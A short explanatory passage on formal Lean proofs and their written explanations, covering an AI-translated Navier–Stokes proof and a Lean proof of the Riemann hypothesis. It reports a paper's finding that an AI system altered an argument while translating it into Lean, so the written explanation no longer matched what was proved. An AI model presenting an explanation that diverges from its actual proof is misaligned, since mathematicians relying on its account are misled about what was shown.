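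A formal proof also doesn't show that the written explanation accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, and then prove the theorem in a different way. They conclude that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. When this happens, the Lean theorem still holds, but the written argument has to be checked separately.

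Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis directly in Lean, so mathematicians are now working from the Lean code to an explanation people can read. Rubinstein's draft of one, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and doesn't fully prove any of them.
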